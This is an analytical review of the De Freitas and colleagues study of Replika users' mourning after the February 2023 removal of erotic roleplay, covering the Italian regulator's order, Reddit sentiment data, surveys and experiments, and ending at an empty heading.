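# The Harvard Business School study of grief after Replika's February 2023 update

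## What changed in Replika in February 2023, and what did the study set out to test?

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, a chatbot designed for a lasting social relationship as a friend, partner or confidant. In February 2023 its maker, the San Francisco company Luka, stopped the chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay (ERP), a paid feature that had let users flirt and exchange sexual messages with them. Many users wrote that the companion they knew was gone, and some described grief. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated the episode as a natural experiment, a comparison built on a real event the researchers did not control. They tested whether users saw the chatbot as a different individual after the update, and whether that perception accounted for their distress.

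### The app and its customers

Luka released Replika in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said the idea grew out of a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. By January 2023 the app had reached ten million users, of whom more than two million were active, according to the working paper. Some wanted a friend or someone to talk to, and others used the app to experiment or learn about themselves. De Freitas and colleagues describe the typical user as someone who wants to be more social and has few offline friends, often living in a small town or going through a hard time such as a death in the family.

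Basic conversation was free. A subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life, and it let users choose whether their companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. It also included voice calls, virtual and augmented reality, and ERP. Users could separately buy changes to the companion's looks, personality and knowledge inside the app.

Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to a 2022 Harvard teaching case by De Freitas and Nicole Tempest Keller. The share varies widely depending on who is asked. In one of the working paper's surveys, which asked Reddit users about the removal of ERP, 88% called their Replika a partner. In another, on how close people felt to their companions, 37% did. Many users with a romantic companion may have used ERP little or not at all, since company representatives put explicit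 chats at only 5% of conversations at the time.

### February and March 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka, which it announced the next day, according to Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). (The working paper dates the order itself to 3 February.) The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives the reasons. Press tests had found that the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies, and app store reviewers had complained of sexual content. New users had to supply only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block even those who said they were under age.

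Within days Luka removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. A companion that had played along with sexual messages now answered "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. They wrote on Reddit and Discord about heartbreak and sudden sexual rejection, and the reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Kuyda said that month that Replika had never been intended for erotic talk. Users disputed this, pointing to the company's sexually suggestive advertising.

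On 24 March, seven weeks after the order became public, Luka let users who had signed up before 1 February revert their companions to how they had been, including ERP. Newer users did not get this option. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the earlier users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

### Did the Italian order cause the removal?

De Freitas and colleagues write that Luka removed ERP in response to the order. The timing fits, but the text of the order gives the claim less support than one might expect. The Garante told Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days on what it had done. (The working paper instead describes the 20 days as a deadline for compliance.) The Garante did not ask Luka to remove ERP, in Italy or anywhere else. Luka complied by shutting users in Italy out of the app.

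The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that fined Luka, summarises the company's own account from its letters to the regulator. On 3 March 2023 Luka wrote that it had blocked access from Italy and had begun working on stronger age checks and the moderation of inappropriate content. On 31 March it asked the Garante to lift the restriction. Among the steps it listed regarding the order, it said it had limited sexual conversations to users active on 1 February.

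Luka ties ERP to the order no more closely than that in either letter, and the passage describes the arrangement after the March restoration. As the Garante summarises them, Luka does not say in either letter that the order led to the February removal. A company asking a regulator for relief also has a strong incentive to present any tightening as a response to that regulator. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article for Harvard's news site, is more careful than the working paper and says only that the removal came after the Italian authority had raised concerns. The working paper states as fact that the order prompted the change. It probably did, or at least hastened it, but Luka's letters do not confirm this.

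Users chose neither the change nor its date, so it matters little for the natural experiment who made the decision. A bigger problem is that the update and the Italian ban came so close together. De Freitas and colleagues found that Reddit posts turned sharply more negative, but they divided "before" from "after" at 3 February, the day the ban became news. Some of the later posts may have been about the ban, and the researchers did find users who feared that the technology would be banned or sold. According to a footnote in the working paper, Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, so "the update" may refer to a series of changes over some weeks.

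In June 2023, after Luka promised that users in Italy would get a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, Italy's Garante agreed to suspend its restriction on conditions that included an age gate and a new privacy policy. On 10 April 2025, it fined Luka 5 million euros. According to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025), the grounds were that the company had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system for checking their age. The Garante opened a second inquiry at the same time, into how Luka trained the model behind the service, according to its press release, *AI* (2025). Luka has challenged the fine in court. Boles describes the app as still banned in Italy, and the headline of *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP,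 also suggests this, despite the conditional suspension of 2023.

### The authors and their drafts

Julian De Freitas is an associate professor at Harvard Business School. Noah Castelo is at the University of Alberta, and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp and Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp are at Bilkent University in Turkey. They write as consumer researchers, so their outcomes include refunds and customer loyalty as well as mental health. Harvard Business School paid for part of the work. Replika's chief executive helped them post one survey in the company's official Reddit and Discord channels.

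The paper came out as a Harvard working paper in October 2024, and drafts followed on a preprint server between December 2024 and May 2025. The drafts differ in more than wording. An earlier one has seven studies:

1. an analysis of Reddit posts from January and February 2023;
2. a survey of 145 Replika users about the removal of ERP;
3. a survey comparing closeness to Replika with closeness to people, brands and apps;
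4. a survey on how much users would mourn Replika compared with a pet, a car and other things;
5. an experiment in which users of companion apps imagined their companion turning cold, with either a free or a lifetime subscription;
6. an experiment on the option to revert;
7. an experiment on updates that add abilities.

The five studies in the May 2025 draft no longer include the survey about the removal. The limitations section still contains a defence of the survey's evidence, though the main text does not report it.

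Omitting the survey weakens the argument, because it was the only study in which people who had lived through the change said whether their own Replika was still the same one. The survey had faults, since it ran from 21 April to 2 May 2023, after the restoration, and recruited in Reddit communities that had spent weeks discussing the event. But without it, the only evidence linking the real update to a perceived change of identity is what people chose to post, supported by experiments in which people imagine an update.

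The published article, "Mourning the loss of AI companions", appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026 and relies more on observed behaviour than the seven-study draft did. Boles reports that it covers 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and to ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The draft covered 12,793 posts, all about Replika. OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 provides a second natural experiment, involving a general-purpose assistant and an update that the company had announced in advance.

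### Identity discontinuity

Every version centres on identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after a change. "Identity" here means being the same individual over time, not belonging to a social category such as nationality or gender.

Philosophers have long tested intuitions about personal identity with invented cases. In Derek Parfit's best-known case, a machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new matter. Parfit asked whether the person who steps out on Mars is the traveller. He used such cases to argue that there is no deep further fact about identity, and that what matters is the continuity of a mental life.

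Psychologists have since put cases of this kind to ordinary people. In a 2014 study that De Freitas and colleagues rely on heavily, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols described a pill that permanently alters only one part of a person's mind. Participants were most likely to say that the result was a completely different person when the pill changed morality, followed by personality, then memories, then desires and perception. Memory's middle ranking is surprising, because people readily say that someone with dementia is "no longer there" when their memories have gone. In 2015, the same two researchers asked the families of people with neurodegenerative diseases and again found that damage to the moral faculty did most to make a relative seem like someone else. In 2017, Larisa Heiphetz, Strohminger and Liane Young found that this perception was strongest when a change affected the respondent's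 own social relationship with the person.

This last result matters most for the Replika case. Removing ERP changed how the chatbot treated its user, but did not obviously change its morals. If people judge identity by the traits that matter to a relationship, a partner who abruptly refuses intimacy may seem to be a different partner. De Freitas and colleagues say that earlier work had not examined this in actual relationships. That seems too strong, since the families in the 2015 study were judging their own relatives. The Replika study was new in asking the question about software.

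The authors define identity continuity at one point as the perceived consistency of the AI's behaviour over time, and at another as its being the same individual. These definitions differ, because a person can behave quite out of character and still be the same person. The survey item in the seven-study draft, "My Replika, after the change, was not the same Replika as before the change", allows either reading, since a user could agree with it and mean only that the chatbot was behaving differently. The authors recognised this ambiguity and, for the later experiments, added a second item on whether the original companion had "ceased to exist".

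### The hypotheses

The seven-study draft has seven numbered hypotheses, which the authors cut to five by May 2025. The first is that changing an AI companion can harm users' mental health because they see the change as the loss of the original. The authors draw on "ambiguous loss", the family therapist Pauline Boss's term for mourning someone who is physically present but psychologically absent, such as a spouse with dementia. There is no funeral and no clear ending for the mourner. The second hypothesis, devaluation, is that users will value the changed companion less than the original and that the company will suffer for it.

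Two more predictions are about how strong the bond is to begin with. Since the 1950s researchers have used the term "parasocial relationship" for the one-sided attachment that people form to figures on radio and television, and viewers can be very upset by the loss of a favourite character. A chatbot replies to its user and appears to care, so the authors predicted that users would feel closer to their companion, and better supported by it, than they do with other products and brands. They also predicted that users would mourn its loss more than the loss of most other non-human things.

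The fifth hypothesis is that users who have put more into the relationship will mourn more when the companion seems to change. It comes from Caryl Rusbult's Investment Model, a theory of human couples in which commitment depends partly on what each partner has already put into the relationship. Investment here includes money, time and effort, though a company can most easily see who has paid. The sixth is that users will react less strongly if they have an option to revert, because they will be less likely to see a break in the companion's identity. The seventh is that even an improvement can cause mourning if it damages the relationship, for instance by letting a companion conduct love affairs with many more users at once.

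Most of these rest on a single causal chain, in which a change to the app leads users to perceive a break in the companion's identity, which leads them to mourn and then to devalue the product. Each link is open to challenge, perhaps the last most of all, since a customer who has lost a feature he paid for has reason to think less of the app whether or not he mourns. Anger at a worse product would also produce refund requests and bitter posts. To support their account over this simpler one, the authors need evidence that users perceived a different companion and that this perception, rather than the missing feature, caused the grief.

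## What did Reddit posts show before and after the change?

In Study 3 of the May 2025 draft, De Freitas and colleagues analysed Reddit posts from before and after the update. They found far more negative posts after the update and a surge of posts mentioning refunds. Posts with mental-health terms also became more common, though they remained very rare. These posts are the nearest thing to a record of how users felt during the change. They have an advantage over a survey taken weeks later because nobody prompted the writers or told them what the researchers expected.

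### How the researchers sorted the posts

The team collected 12,793 archived posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023, taken from every subreddit (a Reddit forum on one topic) with "replika" in its name. They counted the 3,072 posts from the 33 days up to 2 February as "before" the update and the 9,721 posts from the 26 days starting on 3 February as "after".

Two classifiers then labelled each post. Both are based on RoBERTa, a language model that learns general patterns from a large body of text and can then be trained for a narrower task with labelled examples. One, trained on 198 million tweets, labels a post as positive, negative or neutral. The other, trained on several collections of emotion data, labels it as anger, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise, joy or neutral. A single emotion label can be a poor fit for a post such as "I'm angry, grieving, and want revenge", which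 matches at least two of them.

| | 1 January–2 February | 3–28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93.09 | 373.88 |
| Negative posts per day | 22.88 | 140.88 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.00 | 60.12 |
| Negative share of all posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The figures come from De Freitas and colleagues; the negative shares follow from their daily counts.

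### How far the mood shifted

Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards, negative posts outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one, and their share of all posts rose from 25% to 38%. Nearly half of all posts were neutral in both periods. The number of negative posts rose sixfold, but much of that increase came from people posting more, as the total number of posts rose fourfold. The negative share is therefore a better guide to the mood of the forums than the number of negative posts.

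The daily share of negative posts stayed significantly above its earlier level throughout February except on the 25th, when about 26% of posts were negative.

An ordinary fluctuation can look like an effect when only two adjacent periods are compared, so the May 2025 draft also includes comparisons with 2022 and with another update, "Ask Replika". Such comparisons use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison period or group from the change in the one under study. Negative posts rose by 118 a day in 2023. If they had also risen by 10 a day between the same dates in 2022, the estimated effect would be 108 a day. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the update, negative posts would have changed by the same amount in both years.

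The 2022 comparison controls for seasonal patterns, and the "Ask Replika" comparison controls for the possibility that users complain about any update. Seasonal variation was unlikely to explain a sixfold rise anyway, and De Freitas and colleagues describe the negativity around the event as the highest in the Replika subreddits' history. Neither comparison can separate the effect of losing ERP from the effect of the news of the Italian ban.

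### How much of the reaction was grief?

Sadness was the most common negative emotion after the update, averaging 43.38 posts a day, compared with 31.04 for fear, 29.88 for anger and 28.62 for disgust. Surprise averaged 33.88. In the researchers' test of daily totals, sadness did not significantly exceed anger, fear or surprise, and its lead over disgust was marginally significant (p = .069). With only 26 days of data and large daily swings, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but the results are not enough to conclude that sadness was the main reaction.

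In the seven-study draft, the authors treat sadness and fear as signs of mourning, and anger and disgust as signs of devaluation. Adding the daily figures this way gives about 74 posts for mourning and 59 for devaluation. The grouping is rough, because some fearful users worried that the technology would be banned or sold, and some users were sad because they could not get their money back.

Posts labelled joyful also increased, which the authors had not expected. When they read these posts, they found jokes and irony, tips for getting round the filters, declarations of loyalty, fond memories of the old companion, and some posts that were simply misclassified. They interpret many of the posts as defensive reactions to the update. That is plausible for the nostalgic ones, but the mix also shows that a post labelled joyful may not express joy.

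To check the sadness label, two of the authors read 100 randomly chosen posts that the classifier had marked as sad:

- 65 explicitly expressed sadness;
- 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika;
- 40 linked it to the total loss of their Replika.

Nearly all the posts that expressed sadness linked it to the chatbot. But a third of the posts labelled sad did not explicitly express sadness, and fewer than half described losing the companion.

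If the same proportion held for all the sad posts after the update, about 450 of the 9,721 posts, or just under 5%, would have expressed sadness over a lost companion. The number of posts expressing grief could be higher, since this check did not cover posts labelled angry or fearful, which may also express grief. The two readers agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the categories consistently. But both had co-written the paper and knew its hypothesis, so their agreement is weaker evidence that outsiders would have read the posts the same way.

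A post in the "total loss" category also does not necessarily show that the user perceived identity discontinuity. A user who writes "I lost her" may mean that the companion is now a different individual, or that the relationship as it was is over. De Freitas and colleagues infer from the posts that users reacted as they did because they perceived a loss in the companion's identity, but they call the analysis exploratory and concede that its design cannot establish causation.

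### From four posts to sixty-three

To identify posts about mental health, the team searched for a fixed list of expressions such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Four posts matched before the update and 63 after. The total number of posts also more than tripled, so the share that matched rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. At January's rate, about 13 of the later posts would have matched, so the excess was about 50 posts in 26 days, or two a day.

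The increase is statistically significant (p < .001), but its size is uncertain because the starting figure is small. Four more matches in January would have reduced the rise from fivefold to two and a half times. The test also treats posts as independent, although the average user in the dataset wrote more than three.

Posts mentioning "refund" went from three to 321 over the same period, five times as many as the posts with mental-health terms. This suggests that many people were posting as customers as well as mourners, though one suicidal user would matter more than any number of billing complaints. The authors also report that 38% of negative posts contained at least one "marketing-relevant" term, such as "refund", "money", "company" or "luka". In the May 2025 draft, they describe that list together with "reject" and "rejection", so the 38% may include posts with no commercial terms.

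In a second manual check, the authors applied the same kind of coding to 100 posts "related to serious mental health effects such as depression". Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental-health struggles, 32 attributed them to changes in the Replika and 24 to its perceived loss. The dictionary had matched only 67 posts in the two months combined, so at least 33 of the 100 must have come from elsewhere. The authors do not explain in the main text how they chose the 100 posts. They may have included comments, since their discussion refers to "posts and comments" while the counts cover posts alone.

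At least 32 posts in this check blamed changes in the chatbot for the writer's troubles, which is reason enough for a company to take care. But De Freitas and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that the update had a substantial impact on mental health. Two-thirds of the posts did not explicitly mention a struggle, and it is impossible to tell how common posts about struggles were without knowing how the researchers drew the sample.

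Even an explicit mention of suicide can be hard to interpret. One user quoted in the draft had attempted suicide, credited Replika with helping, and was afraid of not getting over its loss. The post is alarming, but the attempt came before the update. Suicide was also a topic on the forum because the moderators' hotline links stayed pinned to the top of the Replika subreddit for weeks, according to the blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023). Some users may have mentioned suicide because they were worried about others.

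Users had also written such posts on the forum in earlier years. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts relevant to mental health from the r/Replika subreddit, all written between 2017 and 2021. That is roughly ten a month, from years when the app had fewer users. The dictionary found only four matches in 33 days across all the Replika subreddits, so it probably missed many posts in January. It presumably missed many in February too, so the real number of distressed posts may be well above 63 and the proportional rise smaller than fivefold.

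*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined companion users more generally, using a causal analysis of language on Reddit and 18 interviews. It found more expression of grief, more attention to relationships, and more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal ideation. If companion users write this way even when no update has removed anything, finding such language on a Replika forum is weak evidence that one particular update caused harm. A sudden rise within a month is better evidence, because companion users' general habits would not change that quickly.

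### The larger analysis in the published article

For the published article, the researchers analyzed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika and GPT-5 updates, and also looked for explicit expressions of loss. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger related to loss also increased. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". These descriptions are closer to the idea of identity discontinuity than the draft's word counts are.

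In the article, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". The draft's figure was 0.65%, mostly because it was a share of all posts rather than only those expressing this kind of loss. If 30 of a forum's 1,000 posts express such a loss and six of those 30 mention depression or suicide, the rate is 20% of the loss posts but 0.6% of all posts. The word lists may also differ. The 20% figure does not mean that a fifth of Replika's users, or even a fifth of those who posted, were depressed or suicidal.

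The label "attachment" could also mislead, because in psychology the word can mean a specific kind of bond, and there is little evidence that people form that bond with chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment. The article's category is best read as meaning only that the posts express loss in the language of relationships.

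The difference in the Replika baseline is harder to explain. The draft's counts imply that 25% of posts were negative before the update, while the article's figure is 13%. The dates cannot explain the gap, because the 30 days before 3 February fall within the draft's 33-day period. A new classifier or a different selection of posts might explain it, but either would normally also change the figure for after the update, which is 38% in both versions. Boles does not mention the discrepancy.

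The baseline for Replika affects one of the article's main comparisons. With a baseline of 13%, the negative share of posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, which fits the researchers' view that the reaction was stronger where the app was designed for intimacy. With the draft's baseline of 25%, the rise for Replika is also 13 points. The reaction to Replika's update may still have been stronger, since the researchers also measured expressions of loss, but the negative shares are weak evidence for it. The updates also differed in ways unrelated to intimacy. Only OpenAI, for example, gave advance notice.

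### When people posted, and who they were

The 3 February cut-off may oversimplify events, since Luka may have changed its filters repeatedly. De Freitas and colleagues respond in a footnote that results from their survey of users suggest the first update affected people most. But Kuyda also announced on 12 February that the filters were "here to stay", according to the blog *replika your money or your wife*, whose author considers this statement the final blow. Users who posted in the following days may have been reacting as much to the announcement as to the chatbot's behaviour.

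The people posting may also have changed. When a forum's traffic quadruples in a month, many of the new posts probably come from people who had rarely or never posted before, and anger is a common reason to start. The share of negative posts could then rise sharply even if no regular user became unhappier. Tracking the same users from January into February would help separate these effects, but it would still miss users who didn't mind the update and wrote nothing.

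The authors argue that they do not need a representative sample because Replika users are a subculture worth studying for its own sake, though they acknowledge that those on Reddit may be especially loyal. They also point out that the posts agree with their experiments, which drew on a wider group of companion users. De Freitas was more cautious when he spoke to Boles. He said the team does not know how much of the effect comes from individual differences, such as having fewer offline friends, but he suspects that both these differences and the apps' design contribute. He expects Redditors to react more strongly than the average person. He also noted that the team measured linguistic markers and made no clinical assessments.

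Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse read the same forums differently in "Replika Removing Erotic Role-Play Is Like Grand Theft Auto Removing Guns or Cars", a study published in the journal *Socius* in 2024. De Freitas and colleagues cite it as one of two earlier works suggesting that such changes can make users less willing to pay or lead them to ask for refunds. They object that it covers only posts written after the removal and so cannot show that the removal changed anything. The objection is fair, but a before-and-after count shows that people became upset without showing what upset them. The title compares the removal to taking away most of what a video game was for, and users who saw erotic role-play that way were objecting to a worse product.

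## Were users mourning a lost companion or objecting to a worse product?

Users were probably mourning as well as objecting to a worse product. In the surveys that De Freitas and colleagues ran alongside the Reddit analysis, users' ratings of mourning did not simply follow their ratings of disappointment, so users who reported mourning seem to have meant more than annoyance. It is much less clear that they grieved because they thought the original companion was gone, since a companion that turns cold or falls in love with other people can hurt its user without seeming to be a different individual.

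### How close users felt to their Replika

For Study 1, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 people from four Replika forums on Reddit. Participants rated their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand they often bought, an app they often used, and their Replika. They rated how much they could count on each when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with the relationship. They showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap.

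Users rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member on all three measures. The paper's abstract describes this as feeling closer to Replika than to one's "best human friend", but the survey's wording was "your close friend". The typical user also has few offline friends, so the result may reflect weak friendships as much as a strong bond with the chatbot.

The survey seems to have run after the update, so it probably missed people who had quit Replika over the removal of erotic roleplay. The researchers matched their sample demographically to one from before the update and got the same main results, but demographic matching cannot correct for the loss of the angriest users.

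Chatbots in general do not seem to inspire this closeness. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of De Freitas's later work, reports that users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The difference could come from the design of companion apps or from the people who choose them.

### Mourning and disappointment

A close relationship makes grief plausible, but people can also be very attached to a product. In Study 2, the researchers tried to separate mourning from disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users, recruited with help from the company's chief executive, to imagine losing various things and rate how much they would mourn each one and how disappointed they would be.

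| Imagined loss | Mourning (0–100) | Disappointment (0–100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.80 | 81.43 | 6.63 |
| Replika | 64.03 | 74.93 | 10.90 |
| Voice assistant | 52.95 | 66.13 | 13.18 |
| Game character | 54.67 | 69.95 | 15.28 |
| Favourite brand | 46.56 | 63.83 | 17.27 |
| Favourite app | 54.41 | 75.41 | 21.00 |

The ratings come from De Freitas and colleagues. The last column is disappointment minus mourning. Users also rated a favourite car, and said they would mourn it less than Replika (52.43) but be about as disappointed to lose it.

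The comparison with a favourite app is the paper's best evidence that mourning differs from annoyance with a product. Users expected to be equally disappointed by losing either one, but they expected to mourn Replika more, rating it almost ten points higher. If "mourning" were just another word for disappointment, the mourning ratings should have been equal too. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain the result, because the same people answered both questions about the same losses. The small difference between Replika's mourning and disappointment ratings also puts it closer to a pet than to an app.

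The ten-point gap in mourning scores is only about a third of a standard deviation. Participants gave a car 52 and a brand 47, so they were evidently using "mourn" rather loosely. Loyal users who guessed what the study was about could have raised their score for Replika alone. Participants were also imagining a complete loss, whereas in February 2023 the companion was still answering.

### What users said about the real update

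The survey of 145 users about the removal of ERP is closer to the event, though the authors later dropped it. It supports both interpretations. Users who agreed more strongly that their Replika was "not the same" also reported more mourning, with each ten-point increase in agreement going with a 6.7-point increase in mourning. They were also more likely to have asked for or considered a refund, by 6.4 points for every ten, though that relationship was less consistent.

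The researchers also had two raters code the users' written comments. Among comments on which the raters agreed, 47% mentioned a change in the companion's identity, 43% said the new version was less valuable and 28% expressed mourning. Just over half of the comments in the identity group, or about a quarter of all the comments, described a complete transformation. Others described milder changes. One user wrote, "She seemed to have a higher IQ before the change", which could equally be a complaint about software.

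Some comments are hard to read as objections to a worse product. One user said the companion had been helping them heal from trauma before it suddenly became "a stranger", and another reported crying every night and wondering "what was wrong with me". These are reactions to rejection, and people rarely ask what is wrong with them when an app loses a feature. By the time of the survey, 81% of participants had restored their original companion, so most were recalling a loss that the company had since reversed.

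### Experiments with a companion that turns cold

Participants in the experiments were users of various companion apps, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They were randomly assigned an update to read about and imagine, so differences between the groups can show the imagined update's effects.

In Study 4, half of the 320 users read that their companion thought and acted as before. The other half read that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to hang out and was cold toward them, but was otherwise unchanged. Half of each group also read that the company let users return to the original companion. The researchers measured mourning by averaging two ratings, how much users mourned "the loss of my original AI companion" and how much they felt life had less meaning because of that loss.

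| Mourning (0–100) | No option to revert | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turned cold | 50.61 | 38.96 |
| Companion unchanged | 8.48 | 16.15 |
| Difference | 42.13 | 22.81 |

The option to revert reduced mourning by 11.7 points among users whose companion had turned cold, a little under a quarter of their mourning. It also increased mourning by 7.7 points among users whose companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being offered a way back made these users suspect a hidden change. Both shifts shrank the effect of coldness on mourning, which fell from 42.1 points to 22.8, so this 19.3-point reduction overstates how much the option helped users whose companion had turned cold.

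This result does not settle whether users were grieving or annoyed by a worse product, because users of any program have less to complain about when they can go back to the old version. The 39 points of mourning that remained are harder to explain as annoyance alone, since the chance to get the old version back should have removed most of it. Perhaps the rejection still hurt, or participants doubted that the restored companion would be the same.

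Coldness is also a poor proxy for a change of identity. A person whose friend stops returning calls may be miserable without thinking that someone else has taken the friend's place. The scenario even specified that the companion was otherwise the same.

Two supplementary experiments have similar problems. In Study S1, 340 users imagined having either a free subscription or a lifetime one that they had enjoyed for years. Those who imagined the lifetime subscription expected to mourn more when the companion turned cold (58.67 against 44.88), but also when nothing had changed (16.02 against 8.28). The evidence that subscription type altered the effect of coldness was only marginal (p = .056). A lifetime subscriber would lose more money as well as a longer relationship, so we would expect this pattern whether users were mourning a companion or objecting to a worse product.

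In Study S2, participants thought a companion's identity changed more when it turned cold or stopped engaging in ERP than when it lost its facial expressions. That fits the earlier finding that traits important to a relationship matter most to identity. But users probably also value warmth and ERP more than facial expressions, so they would miss them more as product features too.

### When the companion improves

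Study 5 avoids the problem of a worse product by having 302 users imagine that their companion had either improved or stayed the same. In one improved version, the companion was better at understanding emotions and staying on topic. In the other, it could talk to thousands more people at once, and was already talking to over 8,000 others and deeply in love with more than 600 of them. (These numbers closely match those in the 2013 film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system.) Participants rated both improved versions as technically more capable than the original.

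Better language skills raised identity discontinuity from 18.41 in the group with no change to 45.69, but raised mourning only from 13.88 to 21.42. So users can think a companion is no longer quite the same one without grieving much. The companion with 600 other loves scored 57.24 on identity discontinuity and 39.97 on mourning, which is about 12 points more discontinuity but 19 points more mourning than the language upgrade.

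Jealousy is an obvious explanation for the difference. Someone who discovers that a spouse has 600 lovers might say "you're not the person I married", but would not usually mean that the original spouse no longer existed. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that an update's effect on the social relationship matters more than whether it technically improves the product. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but it makes identity less central, because a damaged relationship may be enough to cause mourning whether or not users think they have lost the original companion.

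The study's own statistics point the same way. The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause could affect an outcome through another measured variable. It multiplies the update's effect on identity discontinuity by the extra mourning associated with each point of discontinuity. For the language upgrade, the expected rise in mourning is 14.85 points. Mourning rose by only 7.54 points, so something about the upgrade must have offset about half of the expected rise. Most likely, users liked having a companion that understood them better.

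For the companion in love with others, the same calculation gives an expected rise of 21.13 points, while the actual rise was 26.09. Perceived identity therefore accounts for only about six, or a third, of the 19 points by which mourning differed between the two updates. The remaining 12 or so must come from something else, such as jealousy or the loss of an exclusive bond. These figures depend on the study's own model being right.

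Users who saw more of a break in identity mourned more, and they also thought less of the product to about the same extent. The researchers repeated their grief analysis for devaluation and got indirect effects (21.10 and 14.82) almost identical to those for grief.

### Did the perceived loss of identity cause the mourning?

In the experiments, imagining certain updates made people expect to mourn. The researchers measured identity discontinuity but did not manipulate it separately, so the experiments do not show that it is the reason. A participant upset by the idea of a cold companion might agree both that it was "not the same" and that she would mourn it, without the first causing the second.

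The wording of the questions makes this more likely. The researchers measured identity discontinuity partly by asking whether the "original AI companion" had ceased to exist, and both mourning items refer to the "loss of my original AI companion". Anyone who agrees with a mourning item has therefore more or less accepted that the original companion is gone. Participants also answered all the questions on one page. In Study 4 the scales passed a standard check that they measured distinct things, but this does not establish which one influenced the other.

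The analysis of the option to revert also departed from the preregistered plan, the record of intended analyses that researchers file before collecting data. De Freitas and colleagues had planned to test whether the option weakened the link between identity discontinuity and mourning. Users might think the original was gone but grieve less because they could get it back. They instead reported a test of whether the option made users less likely to see a break in identity at all. They disclose the change but present the second idea as following directly from their theory. Because they chose this model after filing the plan, the result needs to be replicated before it is treated as strong evidence.

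The researchers also changed their causal model between drafts. In the seven-study draft, mourning leads to devaluation, but in the May 2025 analysis of Study 5, identity discontinuity leads to each separately. Both models gave statistically significant results for the same experiment, so significance alone doesn't show which is correct.

Participants in all of the experiments predicted their own feelings, and people tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to future events. The Reddit posts record reactions to a real change, but they do not isolate the effect of a perceived change in the companion's identity either.

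A better test would change users' beliefs about identity without changing the product. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) suggests doing this with robots. Researchers would keep everything a user can perceive the same, but describe the robot as either the repaired original or a new copy. If people mourned more when told it was a copy, neither coldness nor a missing feature could explain the difference. Ru cites the published article, which combines its Reddit analysis with seven surveys of 1,452 people. Ru still treats it as a conjecture that judgments about identity lead to feelings of loss.

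### The companion behind the filter

Many users did not talk as though their Replika had been replaced. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) examines posts and screenshots from a Replika forum with 79,000 members. Users often blamed the scripted refusals on the company or its filter, not on their companion. One reassured a Replika that the messages were not her fault. Another asked users not to "berate" their Replikas for what the filter had produced, and some exchanged tips for helping a companion "snap out" of a script.

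These users seem to have believed that the companion they knew was still there and that the company was speaking over it. That belief fits poorly with the theory of identity discontinuity, because it means the original still existed. It fits at least as poorly with the idea that users were only objecting to a worse product, since they comforted the companion about its defects, which people don't do with something they see only as a product.

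The popular word "lobotomized" is ambiguous in the same way. De Freitas and colleagues quote a user who called a companion "basically lobotomized" to illustrate a change of identity. But people usually think of someone who has had a lobotomy as the same person, terribly damaged. Relatives may grieve for that person while continuing to visit. Their grief is close to the "ambiguous loss" that De Freitas and colleagues draw on, and they can feel it without believing that the original person has ceased to exist.

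Rocha also notes that many users disliked Replika's heavy advertising of ERP in the months before its removal, and complained or made memes about it. Yet they mourned ERP when it was gone. They apparently saw sexual content in a company's advertising differently from sexual content in a private relationship. This makes it harder to treat ERP as an ordinary feature that customers had paid for and wanted back. The posts show that some users reacted in these ways, but Rocha does not count how many held any of these views, so the reactions may not have been typical.

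### Is the bond an attachment?

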